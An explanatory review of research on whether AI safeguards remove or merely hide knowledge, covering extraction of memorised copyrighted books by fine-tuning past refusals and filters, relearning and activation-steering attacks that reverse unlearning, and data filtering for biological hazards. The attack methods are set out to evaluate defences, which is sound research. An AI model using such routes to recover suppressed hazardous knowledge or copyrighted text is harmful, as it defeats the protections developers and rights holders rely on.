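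In the cost model, the developer largely sets its own chance of a probe. A strict promise adds legal risk that a vague one avoids, so a developer that cares only about cost will promise little and suppress the behaviour rather than remove it. Publishing the plan lets customers, journalists and rival companies notice if it is weak, which may shame some developers into improving it. But readers of the plan learn only which tests the developer intends to run. They would need the results, or access to the model, to find out what its weights can still be made to do.

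## Do output safeguards leave memorised books in the model?

The EU's code asks developers to test a model without its refusals, and researchers have begun to do the same with books. AI companies cite refusal training, system prompts and output filters as protection against copying, and two American judges ruled for developers partly because nobody had shown them infringing outputs. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), including Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, tested whether models with such protections still contain memorised books. They quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

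The results for a few famous books are hard to reconcile with that statement. The evidence for most of the others is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, because the main measure counts matches as short as five words.

### Models without safeguards

Cooper and colleagues generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They tested only base models, which continue a text and have had no further training as assistants, so there were no refusals to bypass. Their study shows that ordinary training can leave nearly all of a book in the weights.

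The study also shows how easily a developer or a court could underestimate how much a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, yet it had memorised effectively all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A company's claim that memorisation is rare can therefore be true on average but false for a particular novel. Estimates also depend on how much of the text testers give the model as a prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model using short passages, and nearly 80% using longer ones.

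Cooper and colleagues checked that they were not counting chance matches by running the same test on four books published after the model's training had ended. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages that passed were the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The most probable of the other passages had a probability about ten trillion times lower than the threshold. An exact match of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised the text.

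Commercial systems have safeguards, but Ahmed and colleagues still obtained long passages of some books from them. Results varied widely by system and book.

### Training a model to expand plot summaries

Liu and colleagues bought 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. Before testing a model on one book, they fine-tuned it on others. They cut those other books into excerpts of a few hundred words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, and trained the model to reproduce the excerpt from its summary. A company building a writing assistant might fine-tune a model on much the same task.

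They then gave the model summaries of passages from the test book and compared its outputs with the original. Since the fine-tuning examples did not include the test book, any long passage the model reproduced word for word must have been in the model before fine-tuning.

For 15 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned models on each author's other books and tested them on one or two they had held back. For the remaining 32, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. If a model fine-tuned on Murakami recited passages by Margaret Atwood, it could not have produced them by learning her style from the fine-tuning examples.

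### The coverage score

The main measure is "book memorization coverage", the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five consecutive words. The researchers collected 100 outputs for each excerpt and pooled the matches. They discarded any run of five words that also appeared in the summary, because the model could have copied it from there.

Suppose a whole book consists of this 20-word sentence: "The ferry was late, so Marta sat on her suitcase and counted the gulls along the harbour wall until dark." The summary is "Marta waits for a delayed ferry, sitting on her luggage and watching the birds." The model produces three outputs:

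- "Marta sat on her suitcase and sighed." The first six words match the book, so words 6 to 11 are covered.
- "She yawned and counted the gulls along the pier." Six words match again, which covers words 11 to 16.
- "The ferry was late that night." Only four words match, so nothing is added.

Together the outputs cover words 6 to 16, which is 11 of the 20 words (55%), but no single output contains more than six consecutive words of the book. The researchers therefore also recorded the longest passage a model copied in one output and the number of copied passages longer than 20 words.

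### What came back

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had a mean coverage of 7.36% across the 81 books, and it never copied more than 26 words in a row. When it was asked to expand a summary of the opening of *Coraline*, Neil Gaiman's children's novel, it followed the plot but wrote its own prose, which was much more flowery than Gaiman's.

After fine-tuning, mean coverage for the three models was about 35% when they had trained on the same author's other books and about 49% when they had trained on Murakami. These are some of the results for GPT-4o after the Murakami training:

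| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest copied passage after | Copied passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Twilight* | 9.9% | 85.9% | 462 words | 899 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

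The model had almost certainly memorised the first four books. It could not have produced 400 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale* by chance, or worked them out from a summary half as long as the passage. The evidence for the last two books is weaker. GPT-4o supposedly reproduced almost half of John Grisham's *The Client*, but never more than 20 words at a time.

### Why the text seems to have been there all along

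The researchers repeated the fine-tuning experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. The coverage scores were nearly the same as with Murakami (a correlation of 0.98), so the result does not depend on the choice of Murakami.

Next they replaced his novels with Virginia Woolf's, which are in the public domain, and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models reproduced about as much of it as before. But when the researchers fine-tuned on machine-written stories, GPT-4o's longest copied passage was 18 words, the same as without fine-tuning. The training task was identical, so practice at expanding summaries does not by itself make the model reproduce long passages.

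Liu and colleagues think the difference comes from the models' original training data, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. In their view, fine-tuning on familiar books teaches a model to retrieve stored text from a description, and the model then does the same with other stored books. They cite separate research in which repeating some of the original training data during fine-tuning revived knowledge unrelated to the new task.

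The models also reproduced passages that the researchers had not asked for. Of GPT-4o's copied passages longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the summary described. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. The reproduced passages tended to resemble the requested ones in subject, which suggests that similar content can trigger stored text. A summary of a different scene is also unlikely to have given away the wording.

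The control with synthetic stories is imperfect. It used only one test book, and after training on the synthetic stories, Gemini and DeepSeek did copy some longer passages, up to 64 and 90 words respectively. Real novels also differ in quality from machine-written stories, so training on novels may simply make a model better at writing like a novelist. That could increase the number of short matches, but it would not produce matches of hundreds of consecutive words.

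### Llama before and after instruction training

The most direct evidence that safeguards hide text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published two versions of it. One is the base model. The other is the same model after instruction tuning, the further training that turns it into an assistant and includes learning to decline some requests. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure the same books at three stages:

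| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the test books |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Most of the text that returned must have stayed in the weights through instruction tuning, even though the model had stopped producing it. The Murakami novels don't contain that text, so they could not have put it back. The middle row alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that instruction tuning had erased most of the text. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning examples were all in English.

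Coverage did not fully return to the base model's level. Instruction tuning may have damaged some of the stored text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to retrieve it, and these figures cannot show which. Researchers use a similar before-and-after method to test whether unlearning has worked.

This comparison is stronger than the one for the commercial models, where the main baseline was GPT-4o alone. Running every book through the original versions of Gemini and DeepSeek would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues relied on preliminary tests in which those models behaved similarly to GPT-4o. Their full results therefore report Gemini's and DeepSeek's gains relative to GPT-4o's baseline.

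### How much of the coverage is memory?

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the headline coverage figures are invalid. Cooper co-wrote both earlier studies of book extraction and published the critique after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the new results in court.

The first objection is that five words are too few. In the invented example, "Marta sat on her suitcase and" is ordinary English, and a capable model could write it after reading only the summary. Removing exact five-word overlaps with the summary does not solve this, because the model can still combine the names and events it is given into a sentence that happens to match, and it gets 100 attempts at every excerpt. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six count as covered. Cooper found 24 combinations of book and model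 with coverage of 20% to 51% but no copied passage longer than 20 words.

The current version of the study breaks down the covered words by length of run, and the results support the objection. In the Murakami experiments, 76.6% of covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. In the experiments with the same author's books, the figures were 89.8% and 1.7%. Multiplied by mean coverage, these shares put runs of 50 words or more at roughly 3% of an average book in the Murakami experiments and less than 1% in the same-author experiments.

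Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. When they compared each of 30 books with text the fine-tuned models had written about unrelated books, mean coverage was 11.1%. This is higher than GPT-4o's 7.36% before fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuned models write more like novelists. Part of the rise after fine-tuning may therefore reflect a change of style.

Even 11.1% may be too low as a baseline, because the summaries in that comparison described other books and couldn't leak the right names and events. After training on the synthetic stories, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was between 19.4% and 28.2%, depending on the model. Some of that may be memorisation, but nobody can tell how much. So a score of 25%, like that of *Human Acts*, is weak evidence that a model memorised anything.

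Cooper would have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, as the study of open-weight models did. The models could not have memorised those books, so any coverage would come from false matches. Without that control, a reader can't subtract the false matches from the total.

A test by Liu and colleagues eases the worry about leaks, but mainly for long passages. They checked whether summaries that share more wording with the original lead to more copying, and found almost no relationship, with correlations no larger than 0.09. But they measured copying by the longest matching passage, so the test provides little evidence about the short passages that make up most of the coverage score.

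Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation in commercial models. Researchers had already recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it in 2024. The disagreement is over how much text was extracted, and the best measure of that is the share of each book covered by runs of 50 words or more. For GPT-4o, these runs cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. For Gemini, they cover 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. They cover less than a third of the book in each of the other 239 combinations of book and model.

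### Famous books and their copies

All four of those books are bestsellers. Across the whole sample, books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (rank correlation 0.70). The sample heavily overrepresents prizewinners and popular titles, so its averages do not describe books in general.

Liu and colleagues also tried to trace where the models had learned the text. They searched two enormous collections of web pages for the 50 longest passages recovered from each book. About 61% of all these passages, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match. Since 80 of the 81 books appear in well-known pirate libraries, they infer that some of the models trained on complete copies.

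However, about 87% of the passages longer than 150 words also appeared in the web collections, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. This makes removal harder, because a model trained without the pirated books might still memorise much of *Twilight* from websites.

The three models had very similar coverage scores for each book, with correlations of at least 0.90, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. Some of this agreement may come from the method, since all three models received the same summaries. In the earlier open-weight study, models of similar size differed widely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for an Alibaba model. A developer's training choices can evidently have a large effect on what ends up in the weights.

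### The filter outside the model

Fine-tuning a model does not change an output filter, and Google's filter still worked afterwards. For at least ten of the books, Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a notice that identified the book. Liu and colleagues say this lowered some of Gemini's scores. For *Fifty Shades of Grey*, they recovered 716 passages of more than 20 words from GPT-4o but only 69 from Gemini.

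The filter was far from complete. Gemini still reproduced a 445-word passage from *Sapiens*, one of the books the filter recognised.

The experiments with GPT-4o and Gemini used fine-tuning services that the models' developers sell to businesses. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write in a certain style could therefore bring back memorised text without intending to. The models sometimes recite passages that nobody requested, so the customer might publish another author's paragraph without recognising it. An output-level standard would cover this only if the law treats the customer's altered model as part of the developer's system.

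Liu and colleagues argue that safeguards that fail in this way should weaken a developer's fair use defence. When American judges approved the scanning of whole libraries for Google's book search, they were impressed by Google's security and considered the danger from hackers hypothetical. But they acknowledged that poorly secured copies could change the result.

Cooper doubts that these experiments show any harm to book sales. The outputs for GPT-4o alone probably cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book, which is much more than the price of a copy of *Twilight*. They consist largely of fragments mixed with other text. Writing the summaries and putting the fragments in order both require a copy of the book.

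That is a good answer to the claim that readers will use a fine-tuned model as a substitute for the book. It matters much less under a standard that applies to the model itself, like the one in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in the weights were themselves a reproduction, separate from any copy in an output.

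## Do unlearning methods erase knowledge or hide it?

Most experiments suggest that the common unlearning methods mainly hide what a model learned in its original training, although they aim to make it forget. Some fine-tuning also brought novels back in Llama, which is not surprising because Meta had trained it to be an assistant, not to forget them. Many unlearning experiments have no control, and how much an experiment can prove depends largely on its control.

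### Three ways to make a model forget

An unlearning method needs a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set of things it should keep.

The simplest approach is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.001 gives about 6.9. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to produce that text. The loss has no upper limit, however, and a program that keeps raising it will eventually ruin the model. Gradient difference therefore minimises

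α × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set),

where a larger α gives more protection to the knowledge worth keeping. Negative preference optimisation, another common variant, also pushes down the probability of the unwanted text, but measures it against a frozen copy of the original model.

Other methods train the model to give a different answer. Developers can reward "I don't know" over the true answer, or fine-tune the model on false statements, such as that the World Health Organization was founded in 1947, 1949 or 1950. For the 2023 "Who's Harry Potter" model, developers estimated what a model that had never read the books would write, and trained their model to write that.

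A third group of methods scrambles the model's internal signals. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, into a new list. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces disrupted activations at chosen layers, which leaves later layers little usable information. Other text produces much the same activations as before. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B with a forget set on hazardous biology and computer security. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 10,000-fold on the forget set and about 100-fold on related text that the model was supposed to keep. General text was unaffected.

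### Passing the test with the knowledge intact

Each kind of method can pass a question-and-answer test without deleting any knowledge. Raising the loss can teach a model to avoid particular wording, training on a substitute answer can hide the true one, and scrambling activations can keep stored knowledge from reaching the output. A different question may still draw out the knowledge. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that the "Who's Harry Potter" model performed much closer to the original model when tested with another style of trivia question.

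*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can hide information perfectly. The last step in a language model turns the final hidden state into a score for each token, and the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If there are only two tokens and they score 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 88%, and it still does if both scores rise by 5. If a secret affects the hidden state only in a way that raises or lowers every token's score by the same amount, the outputs reveal nothing about the secret, however clearly the hidden state encodes it. In the general proof, the last step sets an upper limit on how much the output reveals, while the earlier layers set a lower limit on how much the hidden state contains. An unlearning method can reduce the upper limit to zero without changing the lower limit.

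To test whether unlearned models retain information they no longer output, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder for each layer to turn its activations into answers. They trained the decoders on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. One question, based on a news article, asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After negative preference optimisation, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the decoder three layers before the end gave the correct answer, 2005. Across three standard benchmarks, the decoders recovered substantial information that the models' outputs no longer gave. Part of this success may come from training the decoders on some of the forgotten material. Running them on a model that had never seen the articles would show how much.

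Similar test scores can also come from very different changes inside the model. Ataee and Triantafillou compared how much 12 unlearning methods altered the sensitivity of the model's loss to small changes in its weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU shifted this measure by about 7% for the forget set, while three other methods shifted it by less than 0.1%. They point out that a large shift does not prove the knowledge is gone, but if a developer reports only test scores, readers cannot tell which kind of change took place.

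### The logic of a relearning test

A relearning test tries to undo the unlearning. A careful version has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the model has learned and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the birth years of 1,000 unrelated people.
2. Unlearn all 1,000, and check that the model now fails questions about them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on 800 of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 200.
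5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a control, a model that never saw any of the facts.

The 800 facts used for fine-tuning do not include the other 200. If the unlearned model can answer questions about those 200 people afterwards, it seems the answers were in its weights all along and the fine-tuning only stopped them from being suppressed.

But fine-tuning also teaches the model new things. It may learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, or that most people in the set were born in the 1950s, and either would improve its guesses. The control measures this improvement. Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 25%, the chance level with four options, to 60%. A researcher can't tell from that score alone how much of the gain comes from hidden knowledge. If the control reaches 30%, most of it does, but if the control reaches 58%, nearly all of the gain comes from what the model learned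 in fine-tuning.

The ideal control is the same model trained from scratch without the forget set, but this is too expensive for modern language models, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes, so most researchers use substitutes. Retraining is practical for small image generators, and *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned generators with retrained ones, with opposite results on two datasets. On handwritten digits, fine-tuning brought back less of the forgotten material in every unlearned model than in the retrained model, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge. On celebrity faces, it brought back more in every unlearned model, which suggests that they had kept some of it.

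### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the clearest early demonstration for language models. They started from a strict definition of removal. Suppose one model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, which is correct, and another was trained in a world where it was founded in 1949. If unlearning removes the date, the two models should end up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training, so that nobody could tell from the weights which date each model had learned.

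The researchers tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), mainly on Llama 3 8B. Three of their four question sets covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge with overlapping questions removed. The fourth covered random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They unlearned each set as plain text, retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions, and tested it on 157 others. They considered only cases where the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep.

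The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method. Applying RMU more aggressively to the historical dates reduced accuracy on retained material to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

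The recovery rate somewhat overstates the amount of hidden knowledge because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four options. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 53%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model has still recovered 28 of the 35 points that reflect knowledge, or about 80%.

The invented birthdays were different: the recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger also ran a proper control on this set by retraining a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what one would expect from a model that retained none of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are learned only superficially and are easier to remove, and they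 warn that tests on such facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

The researchers also checked that their test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in a model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

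The main weakness of the 88% figure is that it has no such control, because no version of Llama 3 was trained without text about the twentieth century. The figure depends on the facts being independent of one another. Failing to recover the facts would not prove that they had been removed either, since a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that revealing some would not reveal the rest.

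### What happens with a control

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed how much the missing control can matter. They used TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have learned anything about these authors because it was released before TOFU existed. Yet when they fine-tuned the model on some of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on others rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. A relearning test on these questions could therefore appear to show recovered knowledge in a model that never had any.

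An optimised prompt can also supply answers itself. In one earlier experiment on hazardous knowledge, an optimised string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a test of about 1,300 questions. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information and that recording enough answers for that score takes only about 1,430, so the string could in principle have contained those answers.

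Question format also affects the results. With that kind of prompt, an unlearned model answered 53.9% of the questions correctly when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be a recovered ability to pick letters. The same doubt applies to Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice scores, though their comparison with the retrained original model reduces it.

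None of this shows that the methods erase knowledge. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%. Five examples cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions. Researchers still use Deeb and Roger's held-out test, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to methods designed to withstand retraining.

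### Relearning from harmless data

If unlearning only hides knowledge, a customer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose might bring that knowledge back by accident, as in the book experiments. Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark concluded that this depends mainly on the topic of the fine-tuning text, so text about wizards would be more likely to bring back knowledge of *Harry Potter* than text about tax. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence structure matters more.

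The researchers took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned the TOFU biographies and made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name. For example, one asked for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956 (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti). The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions. The second set had an average similarity to the test questions of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters must be changed to turn one question into another.

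Similarly worded questions about strangers revived more forgotten names than questions about the same authors did, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the questions about strangers brought names back within a few steps, while the others revived none. This study needs a control less than a multiple-choice test does, because an answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, which a model that had never seen it could hardly guess.

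The names came back because unlearning had raised the loss less on them than on the stock words that began every answer, such as "The full name of the author is". Fine-tuning on similar sentences made the stock words likely again, and the model then produced the names too. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, gradient ascent had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of this unlearning, no names came back, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. Refusal-style safety training was far more vulnerable to this kind of relearning than the unlearning methods.

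They also reran the BLUR experiments and found that the larger datasets had received more training steps. With equal training, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. For *Harry Potter* questions, even "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, worked about as well as text about the characters. However, the score here measured overlap between the model's answers and the original model's, so some of the gain could come from ordinary phrasing rather than recovered facts.

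*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a conflicting result for models made to unlearn hazardous knowledge by misdirecting their activations. Fine-tuning on related text fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not. Related text from one field could even restore knowledge in another. For example, training on biology text could restore knowledge of computer security. The two studies used different unlearning methods and different measures, so both results may be correct for the cases tested. A developer cannot safely assume that screening customers' training data by topic will keep unlearned material hidden.

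### Unlearning in one language and reversing it

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether a model that forgets a fact in one language also forgets it in others. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and taught its facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They then tried to make the models forget the facts about 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, mainly by training them to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

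When Qwen had learned the facts in English, it answered 93% of English questions about the chosen authors correctly. Unlearning in English reduced this by 90 percentage points, but unlearning the same facts in German reduced it by only 17 points, and in Chinese by 7. When Qwen had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning in English cut its Turkish score from 99% to about 44%, even though it could answer only 11% of the questions in English before unlearning.

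The model seems to represent a fact in a form that several languages share and to turn it into words only in its last layers. Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers had hardly changed in how they related the languages to one another. Most of the change was in the layers near the end.

They then reversed much of the unlearning without retraining. They took another copy of the model that still had all the facts and made it unlearn a different group of authors. They recorded how this changed the activations at each layer, which gave them a general direction of "forgetting". Subtracting this direction from the first unlearned model's activations while it answered questions restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. Random directions had much less effect. A direction calculated from English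 questions also worked in the other languages.

This avoids most of the reteaching problem, since the researchers did not train the model on anything and calculated the direction from questions about other authors. But the recovery figures are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the intervention strength that recovered the most forgotten facts and needed the model from before unlearning to calculate the direction. Someone with access only to a chatbot's public interface cannot do any of this.

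The facts in this study were also invented, few and added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three unlearning methods left little of such facts to recover, whereas Xiang and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues recovered a good deal. The type of fact therefore cannot fully explain the results, and the unlearning method, the amount of unlearning and the means of recovery must also matter. Ataee and Triantafillou expect that removing a shallowly added fact needs only a small change to the weights, while removing a broad capability may need changes throughout the model. Success in removing facts about invented authors is therefore weak evidence that the same method could remove a dangerous skill.

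### Erased knowledge that is visible in the weights

Nobody can read a fact directly from the weights of a large language model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using networks with only two layers. The input is a row of on/off switches, and the network has to detect whether any of several combinations, such as switches 6, 10, 11 and 15, is fully on. The trained weights show a pattern for each combination, so researchers can see whether that pattern survives unlearning.

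Kodama and colleagues erased a combination in three ways, each time until the network no longer detected it but still detected the others. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to get better at the unwanted combination, then moves the original network's weights in the opposite direction from the copy's. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random starting weights to imitate the old one, using only examples of the combinations worth keeping. The researchers then fine-tuned each network and counted it as recovered if it detected 80% of examples of the erased combination within 60 rounds.

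| Method | Change in the pattern (0 = none, 1 = no resemblance left) | Median rounds to recover, training on the erased combination | Networks that recovered, training only on other combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors left the pattern almost untouched. The networks failed the test because of tiny changes to their weights, and training on unrelated combinations often reversed those changes. Kodama and colleagues checked whether the weights were drifting at random and found that, after task-vector erasure, the weights moved almost exactly back along the path the erasure had taken. Recovery after unrelated training was even more frequent when combinations had some switches in common, reaching 100% for task vectors and 83% for gradient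 ascent, but only 6% for distillation.

The distilled network never trained on the erased combination, so it serves roughly as the control that language model studies lack. It needed 17 rounds to learn the combination, while the network that had undergone gradient ascent needed 7. The difference suggests how much of a head start the hidden pattern gave. The comparison is limited by the size of these networks, which handle a few dozen switches, whereas a fact in a language model may be spread over many layers and mixed with thousands of others.

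### Looking for hidden knowledge without an attack

Relearning tests are slow, and each one covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to detect suppressed knowledge from a model's activations alone. They gave a model a question about Harry Potter at Hogwarts, then the same question about an invented Alex Ryden at Crystal Academy, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. This cancels most of the effect of the wording. The differences from many such pairs should point in similar directions if the model has learned about Harry Potter, and scatter if it has not.

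The researchers compared 96 questions about *Harry Potter* with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, and their main measures of scatter separated the two sets in all ten models they tried. The size of the gap depended heavily on the layer measured. For the best measure, it was 21.5 standard deviations when they picked the layer that separated the sets most clearly, but about 1.7 at a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the model, where it was still statistically significant.

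Distinguishing a world-famous wizard from an author who never existed is also easier than distinguishing suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal comparison would be a model trained without the concept. They had no such model, so they instead applied five unlearning methods to three models and checked whether the scatter predicted how well various attacks would recover the knowledge. Across about 45 unlearned models, the strongest correlations were only about 0.5. Greater scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery when the attacker optimised a prompt or altered the activations. No measure reliably predicted the result of a fourth attack, which tries to detect whether particular text was in the training data. Within individual layers, the strongest correlations were much higher, about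 0.85 for optimised prompts and 0.89 for examples in the prompt, but these came from only 11 and 15 models respectively. For optimised prompts, greater scatter at the layer with the strongest correlation went with less recovery, the reverse of the overall result.

A reading can therefore mean different things depending on the attack, the layer and the measure. The method may still help researchers decide which models to test more thoroughly, but it is too inconsistent to prove to a court that a developer has removed anything.

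## Can knowledge be kept out of a model, and what does that cost?

A developer can keep knowledge out of a new model by never training it on the relevant text, which adds little to the cost. But most legal claims concern models that already exist. The methods for these models either cost nearly as much as training a new one or are less certain to work.

### Training again without the data

Retraining from scratch on a cleaned dataset gives the strongest guarantee, since text that was never in the training data cannot have shaped the weights. But each retraining costs as much as the first training run. In *AI model disgorgement*, a survey of ways to undo the effects of improperly used data, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) also point out that even two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently, so software that a business has built around the old model may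 break with the new one.

Saved copies of a model can shorten retraining. Developers often store the weights at intervals during training, and can restart from the last copy made before the disputed text first appeared. If a book first appeared 90% of the way through, the developer repeats only the last tenth of the run. But a novel quoted all over the web will probably appear near the start, and then the saved copies hardly help. A developer could schedule risky material for the end of training if it knew in advance which material was risky.

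A developer that has split its data among separate small models to prepare for erasure requests can delete the model trained on the disputed text without retraining anything, as Achille and colleagues note. A finer split means less to delete, but each query has to pass through more models, storage costs rise, and accuracy may fall because each model is trained on so little text. A compromise is to train one large core on data that nobody is likely to contest and attach small components trained on the rest. This allows instant deletion, again with some loss of accuracy.

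### Filtering the data before training

The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their two-stage filter first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 90% of them. A small language model then checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as hazardous. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had caught, about 8.4% of the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

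The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they had the model rate each answer separately so that it could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning did not fall.

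The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those methods' protections but did not weaken the filtered models' resistance, as one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

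A model trained on filtered data can still learn the subject later. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover several kinds of weapon, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

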